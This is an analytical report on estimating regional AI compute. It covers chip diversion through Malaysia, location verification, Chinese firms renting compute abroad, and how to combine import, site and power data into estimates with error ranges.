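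Nvidia previously claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*). On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his opening statement, he said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission makes it harder to doubt that diversion happens, but it doesn't help to choose between the estimates of 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

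### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. She describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

The gap would pay for about 78,000 H100s at $330,000 per eight-GPU server, or about 62,000 B200s in complete servers, which are equivalent to 156,000 H100e. It could therefore represent between 12% and 24% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all diversion to China. That median already covers every route, so adding the gap to it would double-count chips.

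China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's, and some innocent explanations are too small to account for the gap. Differences in timing have little effect on a two-year total. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, but this normally adds only a few per cent.

Classification is harder to rule out because it probably caused the large mismatches between US and Taiwanese records on individual codes. If the gap between China and Malaysia remained about as large across all three computer codes, classification could not be the main cause.

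China and Malaysia may also record different trading partners for the same goods. China records imports by country of origin, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would show whether enough servers took such a route to explain the gap.

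This difference also means the Malaysian gap can miss some diversion. A server made in Taiwan that reaches China through Malaysia would count as Taiwanese in China's records. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. They acknowledge that the country-of-origin rule can produce such a gap, and that some of the goods are ordinary servers, which need no licence.

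One estimate separates AI servers from ordinary servers by dividing the value of the trade by the number of units. Units from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000. If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and a server with eight B200s costs about $410,000, an average of $350,000 means that 85% of the units were AI servers and that ordinary servers made up less than 1% of the value.

That is strong evidence for 2026, when the average price jumped, but much weaker evidence about the $3.2 billion gap in 2024 and 2025. A high price also doesn't prove that a shipment was illegal. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H20 until the United States restricted it in April 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they imported almost $18 billion worth. Some of those H20s could have been in servers from Malaysia. Licensed H200s could explain part of the 2026 trade, though US officials said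 in July that very few had shipped.

The gap is therefore good evidence that Malaysia's records of exports to China are incomplete, and moderate evidence of diversion. Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The rule doesn't apply to ordinary servers, so if the gap fell soon after that date, that would suggest accelerators made up much of it. Malaysian officials could also compare the permits with China's import records.

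Counting only seizures gives a far lower minimum. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that officers seized 72 servers worth about 13 million US dollars in June 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October. Together, the two seizures equal about 0.2% of the 2026 trade that Nanos and colleagues consider suspicious. The seized accelerators never reached China, so they don't belong in its total, and they don't belong in Malaysia's operating total either.

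### Megaspeed's imports and site counts

Investigators can also compare what one company imported with what inspectors find at its sites. Epoch AI cites a report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's site checks found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. This leaves 50,000 accelerators, or 37% of the imports, without a known location. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of these were B200s, so it counts them as about 111,000 H100e.

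Some of the missing accelerators could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not check, or Megaspeed could have sold them legally, so they may not have gone to China. The two counts might also define a GPU differently, since Nvidia has sometimes counted a B200 as two. An analyst can record the 86,000 at the sites where Nvidia found them and list the other 50,000 as unlocated, without assigning them to Malaysia or China.

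In November 2026, US authorities confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed. They also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, were re-exported (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026).

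Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed responded by announcing an audit to account for all its restricted accelerators. The audit would be most useful if outside inspectors matched each accelerator's serial number to the import records. Even then, it would show only where the accelerators were in late 2026, and some could have been elsewhere a year earlier.

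### Checking where an accelerator is

Site inspections like Nvidia's are one form of location verification, which means checking where an accelerator is after its sale. Another form uses signal delays. A trusted server sends a message to the accelerator and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

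Maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from an accelerator in 10 milliseconds, the accelerator is at most 1,500 km away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from a nearby accelerator on a slow network. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, but not enough to distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

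Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed the options in a 2026 CSET report, which Feldgoise explains to Tavenner. They compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation (including satellite positioning and signal delays) on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by signal delay met all four criteria.

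The CSET researchers compared the costs of physical inspections and signal delays by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted accelerators per dollar than signal delays did. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up a delay-based system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. The CSET researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results, because signal delays have what Feldgoise calls serious limitations.

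One weakness of location verification is that it is hard to prove which accelerator sent a reply. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that current methods rely on secret keys stored on the chip, which someone with physical access might extract. They propose identifying each accelerator by small physical differences in its hardware. The method correctly re-identified up to 100% of accelerators in small tests, but a national system would have to distinguish millions.

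Location checks could produce a list of individual accelerators with a recent location for each, which no customs record provides. The accelerators that responded would set a minimum count for each country. The rest would remain uncertain, because a missing response could mean either that an accelerator is in a warehouse or that it was diverted and its owner disconnected it. For example, none of the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would respond.

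Location checks could also help replace the guess about how much diversion goes undetected. Suppose inspectors chose 1,000 exported accelerators at random from many different owners and could not find 50 of them. About 5% of all exported accelerators would be missing, with a margin of error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. Not all of the missing ones would be in China, but this would be much better evidence than detection rates for tax evasion. However, CSET mainly wants the checks to produce leads for investigators, who would focus on suspicious owners. Results from those owners alone would exaggerate the overall rate.

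Critics doubt that tracking would work on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation, and that an accelerator's location doesn't show who is using it. The cost estimates from CSET and IAPS weaken the infrastructure objection, at least for occasional checks. The objection about users is correct, but a count of hosted compute needs only the location.

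The US Congress is considering a law that would require such checks. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced accelerators before export. These could include regular location checks, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion. In November 2026 the bill was moving through Congress as part of the annual defence bill, a route that R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises for limiting debate.

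A location-verification requirement that applied only to new exports would miss accelerators already abroad. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a firmware update could add delay-based checks to these older accelerators if their owners installed it. Even without them, the requirement would cover about 60% of all accelerators exported by the end of its first year if exports kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

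Nvidia has been reluctant to endorse the bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It also faces pressure from China. Schneier (2025) reports in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that the country's cyber regulator met with the company in 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. If such suspicions lead buyers to refuse the software or choose other makers' chips, the checks will cover a smaller share of the accelerators in the countries where records are weakest.

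## Who uses the accelerators that stand in a region?

A location check can confirm that an accelerator is in Malaysia, but the company running work on it could be anywhere with an internet connection. In cloud rental, a provider installs the accelerators and sells access to them by the hour or under multi-year contracts. The customer sends programs and data to the servers and gets results back. No goods cross a border, so customs offices record nothing after the original import. The site's cooling equipment and power supply look the same whoever the customer is, and the electricity bill goes to the operator.

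Providers know more because they have contracts and billing records, although these may name only a subsidiary or a reseller. King (2026) knows of no provider that tells the public or the US government how much compute Chinese companies rent (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that BIS, the US export-control agency, gave no figure for the compute involved when it extended its rules to remote access in November 2026.

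### Chinese companies' use of accelerators abroad

Most of the public evidence comes from individual deals. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the US think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). These chips add about 37,500 H100e to China's used compute. They may not be in Japan, since a Japanese company can also run data centres abroad.

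The Tencent deal also shows why analysts shouldn't estimate the number of accelerators by dividing rent by the purchase price. The rent works out to $80,000 per B200, while a B200 in a complete server costs about $51,000 to buy. The rent also covers electricity, the building and the provider's profit. Dividing the $1.2 billion rent by the purchase price would give about 23,500 accelerators, over 50% more than the true number.

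Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report that TechSpot summarises. The newspaper's sources described a steady move to foreign sites after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20. The Carnegie Endowment expects much of the new compute in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. It also says that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

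Company accounts can also hint at who uses a region's accelerators. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) reports that DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company expanding in Johor, Malaysia, got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer. Reuters presumes that this customer is ByteDance. The revenue share alone does not show that ByteDance uses 69% of DayOne's accelerators, because some of the revenue may pay for ordinary servers, or for space in which tenants install their own machines.

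The compute that Chinese companies use may even include accelerators in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

Until November 2026, renting accelerators in other countries was generally legal too. Tencent's 15,000 B200s provide about 50 times the compute above which the new rule requires a licence. Splitting a contract between sites won't necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS adds up the compute in data centres that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies when a data centre starts renting its existing accelerators to Chinese customers.

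The users of accelerators can therefore change much faster than the accelerators' location. Days before the rule appeared, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to secure more capacity abroad. By early December, according to Nanos and colleagues, operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. An estimate of rented compute from spring 2026 could be badly wrong a year later, even if no accelerator has moved.

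### How much compute is open to rent

King uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how much compute Chinese companies could be renting at most. The method starts with all the accelerators sold and subtracts those that are not for rent:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All accelerators sold from 2022 through 2025 | About 20 million |
| Subtract sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services | About 16 million |
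| Subtract compute that the leading US AI developers use | About 11 million |
| Sort through the Nvidia customers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" | About 9 million |

The resulting 9 million H100e is a very loose upper limit on how much China rents, because it includes everything that banks, start-ups and universities around the world rent. Subtraction also magnifies percentage errors. Lowering the 20 million by 10% would remove 2 million H100e from the final figure, or 22%.

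The dates may not match either. The 20 million covers sales only to the end of 2025, but the compute King subtracts for US developers includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026. King allows at least three to six months for testing before a site opens. If the delay is only about three months, as Epoch AI usually assumes, some of those sites contain accelerators sold in 2026, which the 20 million excludes, so King has subtracted too much.

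King's lower figure of 670,000 H100e comes from journalists' reports of what Chinese companies rent. It is probably the better estimate, and King thinks the true number is close to it if the reports are accurate. The true number could still be lower, since a report may describe capacity that a company has reserved but can't use yet. King also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that gives about 1 million H100e. That is more than a third of all the compute China can access, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at roughly 2.8 million H100e.

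According to King, rental could already be increasing China's compute by more than 60%. This is correct if the baseline is the about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 diverted H100e to that baseline reduces the increase to about 39%. The figures for rented and diverted compute are almost the same by coincidence, since they cover different accelerators.

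ChinaTalk has also suggested estimating how much compute Chinese companies need for AI services and training runs, then subtracting what they have in China. This avoids relying on leaked contracts, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that its demand figures involve more guesswork than its supply figures.

### Compute used by individual developers

Estimates for individual companies are more precise, but they cover few users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates for five US developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

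OpenAI owns almost none of the accelerators it uses, but it has disclosed their total power as 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to IT power. It assumes that the accelerators OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, then converts each type's share of the power into a number of chips. This gives 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million, or about 11% of all the AI compute in operation at the time.

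Spending provides a check, using this formula:

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

For OpenAI, this method gives 1.64 million at the end of 2025, close to the power-based figure. The two agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

Epoch AI has to estimate Anthropic's 2024 compute from its spending. It estimates that by December Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year at about $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. For 2025, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. This would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Site data also support a large total, since Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana,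 built for Anthropic, had 470,000 H100e.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab get their compute from their parent companies. When Epoch AI estimates each lab's compute, it tries to exclude what the parent uses for its ordinary business, such as choosing advertisements, and what it rents to others. Accelerators that Anthropic rents from Google therefore don't count towards DeepMind's compute. Epoch AI is unsure how much of DeepMind's own work supports Google's ordinary business.

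Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but tries to exclude it for OpenAI, which doesn't. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, so the two companies' figures are not quite comparable.

*Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The compute that runs the model on these companies' services counts as used by the countries where the companies are based, even though the model is Chinese.

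Epoch AI's estimates leave out Chinese developers and every smaller user, and they don't show where the accelerators are. Adding up the estimates for the five developers would give only a minimum for US use.

### The United States and China compared

Comparisons of the US and China vary with what they count. King puts China's projected ownership in 2026 at less than 5% of the US total, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage at 9 to 1.

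*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, gives two ratios of US to Chinese compute, about 10 to 1 for the five leading developers in each country and about 8 to 1 for all use in each country. Both can be right if the top five's share of national compute is about 1.25 times as large in the United States as in China (10 divided by 8), for example 50% against 40%. The developer ratio is more relevant to who can train the largest models, while the national ratio also covers the compute available to everyone else.

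Rental can shift such ratios because it adds to one country's use and subtracts from the other's. At the end of 2025, the seven largest US owners had about 15.6 million H100e and Chinese owners had about 1.7 million, including diverted accelerators, a ratio of about 9 to 1. If Chinese companies had rented 670,000 H100e from those US owners, the ratio of used compute would have been about 6 to 1. The effect would be smaller if they had rented mostly from Asian providers.

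### Installed capacity and work done

Totals for hosted, owned and used accelerators all measure capacity, but an accelerator may do much less work than its capacity allows. Even a busy one rarely gets near its peak speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes developers achieve 15–35% of peak arithmetic speed in the main phase of training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, it assumes 5–20%. A region with 100,000 H100e running at 35% of peak would therefore do more arithmetic than one with 200,000 running at 15%.

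Accelerators can also sit idle between requests. Researchers found that Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace had set aside 17.7% of its GPUs for models that received only 1.35% of requests, according to a discussion of *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. The 82% refers to a system that lets models share GPUs. Better software can therefore sometimes increase the work a region gets from its accelerators without importing more.

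Reports of idle data centres in China suggest a larger problem, but the evidence is weak. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports utilisation as low as 20% at some sites and a 58% fall in the monthly rent for an H100 server. Falling rents are consistent with a surplus, but better chips would also lower them. Public projects elsewhere have also had low utilisation, including South Korea's half-used government accelerators.

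Private owners have a strong reason to avoid delays in getting power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, estimate in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW US data centre more than $500 million over its life. Accelerators waiting for a grid connection are therefore unlikely to be idle by choice, but import figures can include them long before they are used.

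### Which measure fits which question

| Question | Measure | What else the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| How much electricity will AI data centres in the region need? | Hosted compute | Power per accelerator and average load |
| Which government can inspect the machines or shut them down? | Hosted compute | Local law |
| Which companies set prices and choose customers? | Owned compute | Contracts that already commit the capacity |
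| How much AI development can the region's companies do? | Used compute | Rentals abroad and utilisation |

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. If a Malaysian data centre rents all its accelerators to Chinese developers, doubling its size doubles its demand on Malaysia's grid but doesn't increase what Malaysian developers can train. Counting compute by owner can mislead in a similar way when a customer has a seven-year contract, because the owner can't offer that capacity to anyone else until the contract ends.

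### Whether hosting brings leverage

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the countries hosting the new data centres will influence who controls AI, what values it reflects and how people use it. A host government can tax a site, inspect it or cut off its electricity, and no foreign owner can operate there without its consent.

Being able to shut down a data centre doesn't mean being able to decide what runs in it. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick show that even owning the machines doesn't guarantee that control, since US companies rent capacity to businesses that serve Chinese models. Host countries may have even less say. In November 2026, the US government decided which customers Malaysian data centres could serve without a licence, which it could do because the accelerators depend on US technology. Malaysia could have closed those data centres, but that would not have given its own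 developers any compute.

A host's bargaining position is probably strongest before construction, when a company can still go elsewhere but wants power quickly. A year's delay would cost $500 million, just over 5% of the value of the 100 MW data centre in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model. A government that could connect such a site a year sooner than its rivals might therefore ask for about 5% of the capacity for local users without leaving the company much worse off. That would be about 5,000 H100e at a site full of GB200-generation accelerators. Without such a condition, local developers would have to compete for the capacity with customers anywhere in the world.

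## How are the sources combined into an estimate for one region?

Customs records, site surveys and sales figures each cover a different part of a region's compute, so an estimator who relies on only one may miss a large error. A safer method is to build two estimates from different evidence, check both against the region's power supply and global accelerator production, and work out why the two estimates differ.

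### Two estimates and two limits

Before looking for data, the analyst has to choose the measure, the date and the unit, for example "H100e installed in Malaysia on 31 July 2025".

The first estimate follows goods across the border:

Installed base = imports + domestic production − re-exports − retirements

The count of imports should end about three months before the chosen date, to allow time for installation. Domestic production matters mostly for China, and should not include servers assembled there from imported accelerators. Retirements are close to zero in a country that started buying accelerators recently.

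The second estimate starts from the sites that researchers have found:

Installed base = compute at known sites ÷ coverage

Suppose a country's known sites have 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI's latest figure for worldwide coverage is 46%, which would put the national total at about 217,000 H100e. The confidence interval for coverage gives a range of 127,000 to 333,000. Coverage in one country could also fall outside that interval.

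The site total and the coverage rate have to describe the same sites. Liang reports that the large sites in Epoch AI's database represented about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e, but if sales kept growing at their recent rate, chipmakers had sold only about 36 million by then. The 12 million probably includes sites that were still under construction.

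That comparison with sales sets one limit on every regional estimate, and the electricity supply sets the other. An H100 needs about 1.42 kW of IT power, so a region with 100 MW for accelerators can't run more than about 70,000 of them.

If the import estimate is much higher than the site estimate, some accelerators may be in storage or have left the country, or researchers may have missed some sites. If the site estimate is higher, researchers may have assumed that buildings opened earlier than they did or contain newer accelerators than they do. Some accelerators may also have entered under a customs code that the import estimate leaves out.

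### How errors combine

Most of these estimates multiply several uncertain numbers. Suppose an estimator knows a site's IT power to within a factor of 1.4 and its compute per megawatt to within a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.1, but the error would be that large only if both numbers were wrong by the full amount in the same direction. Independent errors often partly cancel, so the estimator adds the squares of their logarithms and takes the square root:

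ln(combined factor) = √((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²) = √(0.113 + 0.164) = 0.527

Combined factor = e^0.527 = about 1.7

For a central estimate of 100,000 H100e, the range is then 59,000 to 170,000. Because the errors are squared, the largest one accounts for most of the combined error. Adding a third error factor of 1.1 would leave the combined factor at about 1.7, so refining an input that is already fairly certain would barely narrow the range.

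The calculation fails when two inputs depend on the same assumption, because they can agree closely and both be wrong. Suppose someone assumes that all of a country's accelerators are B200s when they are H100s. Converting import values into H100e would give a result about 1.9 times too high, because a B200 provides more compute per dollar. Converting megawatts would give a result about 1.7 times too high, because a B200 also provides more compute per watt.

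Even independent estimates can agree or disagree by chance. Two estimates that are each accurate to within a factor of 1.7 can easily differ by a factor of 2.1, so a gap of that size doesn't need a special explanation.

### Malaysia's imports

Malaysia is hard to estimate because it buys accelerators for its own data centres, assembles servers for export, and has been a route for diversion to China. Chai (2026) reports in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* that the country has attracted more than $34 billion of investment from nearly every major US and Chinese hyperscaler. In Epoch AI's cost model, that sum would pay for about 0.9 GW of fully equipped data centres or 2.8 GW of buildings without servers, so the investment figure gives little indication of how many accelerators are running.

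The import data are better. According to the market research firm TrendForce (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. Of this, $5.33 billion arrived between February and April. Some buyers were probably rushing to get GPUs before a US export rule that was due to take effect on 15 May.

Figures for the same month can conflict even when they come from the same agency. TrendForce puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.40 billion, about fifteen times the $161 million of a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives $1.87 billion, less than five times the $402 million of a year earlier. Both cite Taiwan's International Trade Administration. They may have used different sets of codes, or the agency may have revised its data. A broader category in one source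 can't alone explain the difference, because TrendForce has the higher figure for 2025 but the lower one for 2024.

Those March figures also help bound the 2024 total. Twelve months at $161 million would be about $2 billion, and TrendForce's comparison means GPU imports for the year were below $6.45 billion. Adding the first four months of 2025 gives a total of $8.4 billion to $12.9 billion, or about $10.5 billion in the middle. Imports before 2024 were probably small, since Tom's Hardware puts Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2023 at only $3.4 million.

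The estimate must also account for equipment that did not stay in Malaysia. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. If they arrived at a steady rate, about $2.5 billion would have left Malaysia by April 2025, equal to roughly a quarter of its GPU imports. That figure excludes servers that Taiwan built and Malaysia only forwarded.

Malaysian factories also supply other countries. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If each rack held four servers with eight H100s each, the plant would need $4.8 billion of baseboards a month, enough to use up all of Malaysia's GPU imports for January to April in about six weeks. The plant surely used less, because 5,000 racks a month is its maximum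 and many racks hold ordinary servers, but exports of finished servers could still be very large.

Megaspeed's 50,000 unlocated accelerators add to the doubt, and no agency publishes the share that stayed, so an estimator has to choose a range. These are reasonable values for the four inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU imports, January 2024 to April 2025 | $10.5 billion | $8.4–13 billion | 1.25 |
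| Share of the value that was AI equipment | 80% | 64–100% | 1.25 |
| Share that stayed in Malaysia | 55% | 35–85% | 1.55 |
| Import price per H100e | $30,000 | $21,000–42,000 | 1.4 |

The price depends on what crossed the border. An H100 on a baseboard costs about $30,000 and one in a complete server about $41,000, while a B200 in a complete server works out to about $20,000 per H100e. Domestic production and retirements are both close to zero, so the calculation is:

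$10.5 billion × 80% × 55% ÷ $30,000 = 154,000 H100e

If the errors are independent, the combined error factor is about 1.9, which gives a range of 81,000 to 290,000 H100e at the end of July 2025. The share that stayed accounts for nearly half of the sum of squared logarithms, more than any other input. Knowing that share to within 10% would reduce the combined factor to 1.6.

### Malaysia's power and sites

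The site method needs accelerator counts, which are scarce for Malaysia. ChinaTalk calls a Johor cluster involving ByteDance and Oracle the biggest variable in its estimate of what Chinese companies use abroad, but gives no count for it. TrendForce notes that Alibaba Cloud opened its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025, but also gives no count. A list of sites without counts can't be scaled up, so the second estimate has to start from power.

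Breached.company's *The Digital Silk Road in Suitcases* cites an estimate by the property consultancy Jones Lang LaSalle of nearly 2,000 MW of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia combined. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and undated, and it may include capacity that has no electricity yet. If Malaysia had a quarter to a half of the total, it had 500 to 1,000 MW, with a central estimate of about 700 MW.

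Converting that into accelerators takes three more assumptions. Dividing the capacity by 1.2 allows for some or all of it being facility power. The share that feeds accelerators might be from 15% to 50%, with a middle value of 27%, because most data centres built before 2024 serve ordinary computing. Each megawatt of IT power probably supported about 800 H100e, since most of the accelerators would have been H100s or H200s, with some from the newer generation.

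700 MW ÷ 1.2 × 27% × 800 = 126,000 H100e

The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 2.1, which gives a range of 60,000 to 260,000. The input with the largest effect here is the share of power that feeds accelerators.

The two central estimates differ by only about 20%, but given their errors, they could have differed by a factor of 2.6 even if both methods were sound. They also share an assumption about the mix of accelerators, so averaging them shouldn't narrow the range by much. A reasonable estimate is that Malaysia had about 140,000 H100e installed at the end of July 2025, with a range of 70,000 to 280,000.

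Data-centre power is also evidence that imports exceeded deployment. If all $10.5 billion had gone to AI equipment that stayed in Malaysia, the country would have had 350,000 H100e. Running that many H100s would take about 500 MW of IT power, or 85% of the IT power assumed for all the country's data centres combined. That would leave very little for the ordinary cloud services that many of them provide.

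The estimate for Malaysia fits easily within the world total. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 10 million H100e were operating worldwide in July 2025, so Malaysia would have had about 1.4% of the total and about 8% of the compute outside the United States and China.

Projecting the estimate to a later date adds another uncertain factor, the growth rate. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions worldwide have grown 2.5-fold a year. If Malaysia's additions had grown at the same rate, it would have had about 220,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and nearly 600,000 at the end of 2026. Its growth may have been slower, because companies probably made some of their early 2025 imports sooner than they otherwise would have, and Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia in November 2026. Newer import data would be much better than this extrapolation, especially if combined with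 data on Malaysia's exports to all destinations and the load that its electricity companies have connected.

### ChinaTalk's total for China

China has the opposite problem, with several published estimates that seem to contradict each other. The most detailed public breakdown is ChinaTalk's, which adds up every way that Chinese companies can get compute:

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
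|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Diverted | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal purchases include about 1.5 million H20s, but these add only 224,000 H100e because they are slow at arithmetic. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, a 2026 article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, Epoch AI's import data show that China has about 18% of the world's accelerators but only about 10% of its compute. The H20s' low speed helps explain the difference.

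Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the domestic row. The other 200,000 or so comes from nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's T-Head with about 70,000.

ChinaTalk estimated both rental and diversion in 2025 with Monte Carlo simulations, which use repeated random draws, as Epoch AI's diversion model does. Accounting for one news story, the Supermicro case, raised ChinaTalk's median for diversion in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The rental simulation includes a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, which works like the coverage correction in a site survey and is just as hard to verify.

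ChinaTalk's overall range is probably too wide for its stated 90% confidence. The low ends of the four rows add up to 1.75 million H100e and the high ends to 4.8 million, almost exactly the published limits. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were near the same extreme. Because the total is a sum, the estimator should add the squares of the errors themselves, not of their logarithms, and take the square root. If the four errors are independent, this gives a range of roughly 2.2 million to 4 million.

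A second ChinaTalk article, based on demand for compute, also estimated about 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after they had finished. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it is probably luck because the ranges are so wide. ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude.

### Why China's share is 5%, 10%, 14% or 15%

ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates makers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of the same total at just over 5%, or about 1.05 million. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes:

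| Step | H100e added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count of official purchases | 1,050,000 | 1.05 million |
| ChinaTalk's higher count of the same kinds of accelerators | 110,000 | 1.16 million |
| Chinese makers other than Huawei | 200,000 | 1.36 million |
| Diverted accelerators | 450,000 | 1.82 million |
| Accelerators rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 2.84 million |

Rental accounts for 57% of the gap and diversion for another 25%. Only the 110,000 in the second row, about 6% of the gap, comes from different totals for the same kinds of accelerators. That difference may come partly from the dates covered, since ChinaTalk includes A100s that Chinese companies bought from 2020 onward, while Epoch AI's sales estimates start in 2022.

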